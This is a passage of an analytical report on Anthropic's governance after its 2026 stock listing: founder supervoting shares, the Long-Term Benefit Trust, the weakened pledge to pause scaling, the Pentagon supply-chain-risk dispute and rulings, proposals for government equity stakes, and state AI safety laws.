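| T | The trust, which has one share | No | Elects most of the directors |
| F | A company owned by seven founders, which has one share | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |

The general vote covers most matters put to shareholders, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. Issuing more stock to the public does not reduce the founders' 50.1%. Anthropic told buyers of Class A shares that they generally could not affect any result, "regardless of how they vote".

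The listing also took away the investors' seat on the board:

| Who chooses the directors | Seats before the listing | Seats after the listing |
|---|---|---|
| The trust | 4 (one empty) | 4 |
| Holders of common shares | 2 (Dario and Daniela Amodei) | – |
| Holders of voting preferred shares | 1 (Yasmin Razavi) | – |
| The general vote, in which the founders have a majority | – | 3 |

Investors commonly give up their special rights when a company lists, as Kaplan and Strömberg found in most of the contracts they studied. Ordinary shareholders normally gain the votes these investors give up, but at Anthropic the founders gained them.

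The trust's position is a little weaker than it looks in the table. According to Zinner, one of the four directors it chooses needs an additional approval. Four is the smallest majority on a board of seven, so the trust can be sure of a majority only with that approval.

Founder control doesn't seem to have put many investors off. On 17 November, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares for $70 to $78 each (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). A day later it priced 980 million at $83. The offering closed on 20 November and, together with a private sale of Class N shares, raised about $117 billion after fees. Investors might have paid even more for shares with real votes, as Wasserman's survey of start-ups would suggest.

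### How little the founders own

Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, a stake worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Lichtenberg also reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. That implies a total of about 17 billion shares, so the founders together owned about 10% of Anthropic before the listing and about 9% afterwards.

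The founders control more than 50.1% of the general vote, because they can also vote their Class A shares. About a third of Anthropic's stock is Class N, which has no vote, so each Class A share counts for more. On these rough figures, the founders' Class A shares add about seven percentage points, for a total of around 57%.

All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they do, they will own less than 2% of the company but still have 50.1% of the votes. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* cites a report that Dario Amodei owned about 2% in August. That was one of the smallest stakes in recent decades for a founder and chief executive taking a company public.

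Founders of other technology companies often keep control through shares with extra votes. According to figures Lichtenberg takes from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Founders who hold such special shares usually need to keep a fair number of them to keep control, but Anthropic's founders do not, because the single Class F share carries the same votes however few other shares they own.

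Anthropic argues that its seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted in Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). The supervoting plan was meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Bernstein's research on stock listings found that novelty fell less at companies whose chief executives were harder to remove, which gives the company's argument some support. But the founders could use the same protection to start a risky project or to stop one.

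### If the founders disagree or leave

The seven members of the founders' company decide by majority how to cast the Class F votes, so any four of them can control the general vote. The members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders support a merger, three oppose it and one abstains. If 60% of the Class A votes favour the merger, 60% of the Class F votes also count in favour, and the merger passes. A split among the founders would therefore let ordinary shareholders decide the outcome, which Anthropic told them they would generally not be able to do.

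The Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. Until then, the group keeps the same power even as it shrinks. If four founders left, two of the remaining three could cast 50.1% of the votes. If those two had also given away 80% of their shares, they would own about half a percent of the company.

After the Class F share goes, Class A shareholders alone will decide the general vote and elect three directors. The trust's Class T share has no expiry date, so it will still elect four. While the founders remain, outside shareholders can't elect directors who want to put profit first, even if they all vote the same way. The trust was designed for conflict with these shareholders, and the listing may have postponed that conflict until the founders have gone.

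Amazon and Google could matter more at that point. They can't vote their Class N shares, but most Class N shares turn into voting Class A shares when someone unconnected to the holder buys them, so a large sale would create new voters.

### Suppliers without votes

Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the listing and Google owned 13.4%, before counting extra shares that the underwriters sold. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC bought $26 billion of Class N shares in the private sale. Five of the seven already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners.

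The suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares do not. AMD had agreed to staged financing, promising to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed its chips. It paid half of that at the listing. Google's purchase brought in about $10 billion at once but reduced the amount Anthropic could request from it later from $20 billion to $10 billion. Broadcom supplies computing equipment, offers to lend Anthropic money to help pay for it, and now owns about $1 billion of Anthropic stock. Zinner points out that these rights are not evidence that any supplier has put pressure on Anthropic.

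An investor in Weiss's calculation could force a release by threatening to let the company close. A supplier would find it hard to do that to Anthropic at the moment, and nobody could credibly make the threat for some time. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The proceeds of the listing brought this to roughly $248 billion, more than three times the $70.7 billion that falls due in the year from 30 September.

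The company's total commitments are a bigger problem, at about $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, an annual rate of about $67 billion, so it has to keep growing quickly to meet these commitments. This gives its managers a strong reason to release new models promptly, even if no supplier asks them to. The founders signed the contracts while in control, so extra votes don't protect them from the consequences.

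### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic considered its trust an experiment, so it gave stockholders a way to overrule the trust. The 2024 post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the company as saying that "failsafe" provisions let sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent.

Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses a language model to check its entries, describes two routes that existed before November 2025. One required 75% of the voting power, not counting Class T or non-voting preferred shares. The other involved majorities of the founders' shares and the preferred shares. Press reports have since put the threshold at 85%.

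Some critics feared that an activist investor could buy enough shares to reach the threshold, overrule the trustees, install managers who cared mainly about profit, and sell once the share price rose. This seemed easier because Amazon and Google held so much of the stock.

The new share classes have made such a takeover much harder. Nobody can reach a supermajority of the general vote without the founders, because all the other votes total 49.9%. If an 85% threshold applied to that vote, the founders would need about 70% of the Class A votes on top of their own Class F votes.

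The founders are now more likely to be the ones who overrule the trust. In early October, loops found nothing in the company's certificate that let shareholders overrule it. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trustees' consent and supermajorities of several classes. The failsafe therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. After reading the registration statement later that month, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

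The employees' Class E votes may have been meant as a check on the founders. *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) reported in September that the company planned to use them as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes them as votes on specified protections. If the founders want to remove the trust, they may have to persuade employees first.

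That may not be very difficult. In the only comparable dispute at an AI company, at OpenAI in November 2023, nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive against the board. Anthropic's founders run the company where these voters work, and many employees own shares that might rise in value if the trust disappeared. But Anthropic has also recruited many people who care about safety, and they might resist a founder who seemed to be abandoning it. A vote held during a crisis would probably depend on which side the staff trusted.

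### Too weak, or answerable to nobody

Most of the trust's critics think it can do too little. Anthropic says in its registration statement that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a release, they would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them, and those directors would then have to overrule Amodei. The release could easily happen before they did.

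Anthropic must give the trustees advance notice of certain major actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of most of the company's shares. This gives the trustees time to influence the directors, but no veto.

Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Three of the four trustees have worked mainly in global health, national security and economics, and the fourth is a physicist. Their backgrounds matter less if they can hire experts or choose directors who understand the technology. But they have little information of their own, so they will probably depend on Anthropic to tell them when something is wrong.

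*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from July 2026, examines who could make Anthropic pause before it builds a more dangerous model. It rules out the company's managers, customers, suppliers and future shareholders, as well as the trust. The essay defines a proper pause as one that applies before release, under a rule the company accepted in advance, and the trust has no such rule to enforce. The trust could still appoint directors who favoured a pause, but that power is slow and uncertain.

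Fried and Reiter's opposite complaint, that guardians answer to nobody, has become more relevant to Anthropic since the listing. They thought shareholders' power to remove the trust might have prevented problems at Anthropic. Outside investors have lost much of that protection because any supermajority now needs the founders' votes.

Both complaints are hard to judge fully because the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement were not public before the filing. loops asked Anthropic to publish both, since the voting agreement might commit the trust to appointing directors in a particular way. The writer argued that a company whose stated purpose is to benefit humanity should let the public know who governs its models. The public can hardly hold trustees accountable without knowing the rules they work under.

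Anthropic's trustees are more independent than the directors of the OpenAI Foundation, most of whom also sit on the board they supervise. But the trustees have less power, since they can't halt a release or choose every director.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's change to a safety promise is the clearest evidence of how much the trust restrains the company. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into levels by how much harm they could do and required stronger safeguards at each level. The company promised that if its models were about to become too capable for its safeguards, it would pause training until the safeguards were strong enough. This promise was one of the strongest safety commitments any AI company had made, because it could delay research as well as products.

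In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer committed it to stopping unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell behind. It would delay development if it considered itself the leader in the AI race and thought the risk of a catastrophe was significant. The company promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts and to publish more about the risks of its models. It also separated the steps it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take.

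The two conditions make a pause much less likely. A company in a close race can usually say that it isn't clearly ahead, and Anthropic makes that judgment itself. If two rivals had models as dangerous as Anthropic's and equally poor safeguards, the new policy would allow Anthropic to continue, whereas the old one would have required it to stop.

Jared Kaplan, one of the seven founders, told *Time* magazine that stopping would not have helped anyone if competitors kept going. His argument is serious because, if the most careful company pauses alone, less careful ones may take its customers and researchers and build the same technology anyway. Szilard's pact on fission research failed in 1939 for a similar reason.

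But the argument would have been just as good in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and already had competitors. The promise was valuable mainly because it applied when stopping would hurt the company. By 2026 Anthropic had more to lose by pausing, and it dropped the unconditional promise before keeping it had hurt the business. The company argues similarly in its later filing. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company but will not slow frontier research unless the rest of the industry does. It also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI to improve itself.

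Under the policy, the board could approve this change after consulting the trustees and did not need their consent. Their appointees did not yet hold a majority of the board, and there is no public sign that the trustees objected. They may have agreed with Kaplan or been unable to change the result.

The promise to pause fails the test's first condition because control never passed to anyone else. The founders who wrote the promise were still running the company in 2026, and they changed it themselves. At DeepMind and WhatsApp, by contrast, a new owner broke the founders' promises or put them in doubt. Anthropic's founders have kept control unusually well and have sometimes made sacrifices for their principles, as when they refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026. But their control did not preserve the promise, because they came to think it no longer made sense.

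The trust remains untested. Nobody has reported that it removed a director or blocked a decision the founders badly wanted. But it has more influence over the next change of this kind than it had in February 2026. If all seven board seats are filled and the board still has to approve such changes, any change will need the vote of at least one director chosen by the trust.

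## Governments and AI companies, 2025–2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause but refused to drop two limits on how the American armed forces could use Claude. The Pentagon used its position as a customer to demand the right to decide this itself. A government can also order a company to do something, own part of it or take it over completely.

| Method | Legal power in the United States | Has the government used it on an AI company? |
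|---|---|---|
| Purchasing terms | Agencies choose their suppliers and contract terms. Two laws also let the Pentagon exclude a supplier as a security risk | Yes, on Anthropic and its rivals |
| Legal compulsion | The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President put government orders first and demand information. States can pass safety laws | Yes, for information in 2024 and through state laws since 2026. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with an order to supply Claude |
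| Part ownership | Agencies have accepted shares in return for money or approvals. Taking shares by force would need an act of Congress and probably compensation | Proposed in 2026 |
| Full takeover | Old wartime laws allow the seizure of plants that refuse military orders. A lasting takeover would almost certainly need an act of Congress and compensation | No |

The President can't fill gaps in these powers on his own authority. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of steel mills during a labour dispute because no law authorised it.

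### What the Pentagon wanted

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin recounts their dealings with the company in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic received a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed some uses forbidden to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

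In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI would make possible. He offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it wished.

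The Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that the concerns were understandable but that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. The Pentagon's spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons "that operate without human involvement" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). If so, the two limits would have restricted it little at the time. But under the Pentagon's wording, its officials would decide how much human involvement was enough, and they could change their minds later without asking Anthropic.

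The Pentagon also had a practical worry. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, said Anthropic had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit, an arrangement no commander would want to depend on. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

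On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5pm on the 27th to agree. Otherwise he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats seem contradictory, since the first treats Claude as too dangerous to use and the second treats it as essential to national security. Hegseth chose the label, so nobody has tested whether the Act allows such an order.

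Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under two laws, and the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

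### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. The older law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. On 27 August Lin cancelled the designation made under that law, ruling that Anthropic had bargained openly, which is not sabotage. She also found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. Her ruling blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

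The second designation used a 2018 law with a broader definition. Two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the designation on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They held that the law covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product so that it stops working, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

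The courts also differed over why the Pentagon had acted. Michael's memo recommending the designation said the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and again when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin thought the press coverage was the real reason, while the appeal judges thought it was Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term. The memo supports both readings, but Trump's and Hegseth's angry posts make Lin's more persuasive for the measures they announced on 27 February.

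Anthropic argued in its defence that it cannot see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The appeal judges answered that the Pentagon will keep needing new versions and that Anthropic shapes each of them in training. The Pentagon does depend on Anthropic for those versions, as it would on any AI supplier, but it tests each one and decides when to install it. Lin found nothing in the government's evidence to explain why those tests would miss sabotage.

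Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the appeal ruling. She read "manipulate" narrowly because it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage", and she warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the appeal, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

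On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, saying the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon and its contractors can't use Claude in military work. Other agencies may use it, and contractors may use it in the rest of their business.

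OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and Google followed in April. Both companies agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for any lawful purpose, despite the pledge Google's leaders had made on autonomous weapons. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though he was criticising a competitor that had just replaced Anthropic. Anthropic's refusal may therefore have had less effect on how the Pentagon uses AI than on whose models it uses.

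### Who made the decision at Anthropic

The dispute was about permitted uses. The Pentagon did not ask to choose Anthropic's research, releases or managers. In Lin's account of the facts, Amodei and his head of policy met Hegseth, and Amodei announced the refusal. She mentions no role for the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's appointees did not yet hold a board majority, nor did the founders yet hold their 50.1% of the votes.

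Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation may have made the refusal easier to defend to shareholders, but the directors of an ordinary company can also turn down a contract. It probably mattered more that Anthropic could afford to lose this customer. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million, roughly the company's daily revenue by the third quarter of 2026. The other penalties were much more dangerous. Anthropic told the court that together, the penalties could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue, and it has been protected from the worst of them since Lin's first order, on 26 March.

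Anthropic kept this commitment under more pressure than most companies in earlier cases faced. But the people who wrote the limits still ran the company and still believed in them, so it is hard to tell from this case how well a legal design protects such limits.

### Shares for the public

A government that owned part of an AI company might not need to fight over contract terms. On 5 June 2026, Trump confirmed that his officials were considering a plan in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies". *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that White House officials had discussed the idea with Sam Altman for over a year. OpenAI would donate shares to a fund, which might pay dividends to American households.

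That week Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take 50% of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump said he and Sanders weren't far apart on some of the economics. In July the Financial Times reported that Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give a 5% stake to American sovereign funds (Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). At the price investors paid in March, 5% of OpenAI would be worth about $43 billion.

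The public discussion was mostly about dividends and did not settle what voting rights the shares would carry. Ordinary shares would give the government very little control, because the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders hold special voting rights. Even the 50% stake Sanders proposed would not let the government choose OpenAI's board unless Congress also changed the Foundation's rights.

Two deals from 2025 show how much the terms of a US government stake can vary. The government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel without a board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel, the government got a special share that lets it veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or closing certain plants. It paid nothing for that share because it could have blocked the purchase on security grounds. A government that wanted a say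 over AI releases would do better with one special share than with 5% of the ordinary stock.

As of early December 2026, no leading AI developer seems to have given the government shares. When Anthropic listed its stock in November, none of its five share classes was designed for the government.

### The case for and against public ownership

Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, ask whether the public will have any real say in how a few companies remake work and public debate. They point out that European and Asian governments own parts of large companies, and that the US government's stake in Intel has grown to five times what it paid. But they criticise the Trump administration because its deals with more than two dozen companies involved almost no public debate.

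There is also a safety argument for full government ownership. Anthropic says it can't pause alone because its competitors would continue. A government that owned all the American laboratories could pause them all at once, and it wouldn't have to satisfy investors. It would still have to worry about China, which may be enough to keep it racing.

Adam Thierer makes the economic case against government ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He expects officials to decide which companies and technical approaches deserve support, and he thinks this would weaken competition and innovation. He counts minority stakes as "soft" nationalisation and prefers broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone. His objection applies much more strongly to a government that directs research than to one that only collects dividends.

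Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that governments regulate AI companies while depending on them for government operations and, in some cases, for investments and taxes. A regulator would also find it harder to delay a release if the delay cut dividend payments to millions of households.

The Pentagon dispute is another reason to doubt that a state owner would be more cautious, since the government wanted fewer limits. If it had controlled Anthropic, it could have removed those limits without facing a judge. The Army's takeover of atomic bomb research likewise left the scientists unable to insist on conditions. Public ownership is a reasonable way to share profits from AI, but it protects a safety commitment only if a law or independent body can hold the government to it.

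### The safety institutes change direction

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023 to test advanced models and study their dangers. The institutes' researchers worked for the state, so the two governments could redirect them without buying anything or going to court.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In March Wired reported that outside research partners of the US AI Safety Institute had received a new agreement that made reducing "ideological bias" a priority and no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness". In June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for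 AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on demonstrable risks to national security and on foreign AI systems.

ARPA had redirected university laboratories in much the same way in the 1970s. No law protected the institutes' original purpose, and nobody outside government could defend it.

Much of the testing survived. The British institute kept evaluating models for dangerous abilities, and in July 2025 launched a £15 million programme to fund research on keeping AI systems under control. The American centre still tested companies' models under voluntary agreements. It helped OpenAI find security flaws in its ChatGPT agent and published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Work on bias and fairness lost the most. Testing for weapons and cyber risks fitted the new priorities, so its survival is little evidence of how it would have fared under a government that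 disliked it.

### Laws that apply whoever owns the company

A safety law can still apply after a change of owner because it covers whichever company develops the model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. If a company like Microsoft hires a start-up's researchers and puts them to work on such a model, the law covers their new employer.

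A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and it may not punish certain employees for reporting serious risks. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, which an ordinary promise about public releases would not cover.

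SB 53 makes a company's promise enforceable only until the company changes it. A developer that rewrites its framework has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have dropped its promise to pause without breaking the law, as long as it explained why. The law also lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable, which safeguards to use and whether to release a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that in most laboratories outsiders can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything, and SB 53 has not given them that power.

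The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. An investigation and its publicity probably deter companies more than the fine does.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar to SB 53 but gives companies only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban, so New York also leaves the decision to release a model to the developer. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, and the law firm Morrison Foerster says it is the first state to require them.

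Congress could override all three laws, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. States also generally cannot regulate the federal government without its consent, so a laboratory it took over completely might no longer have to obey these laws.
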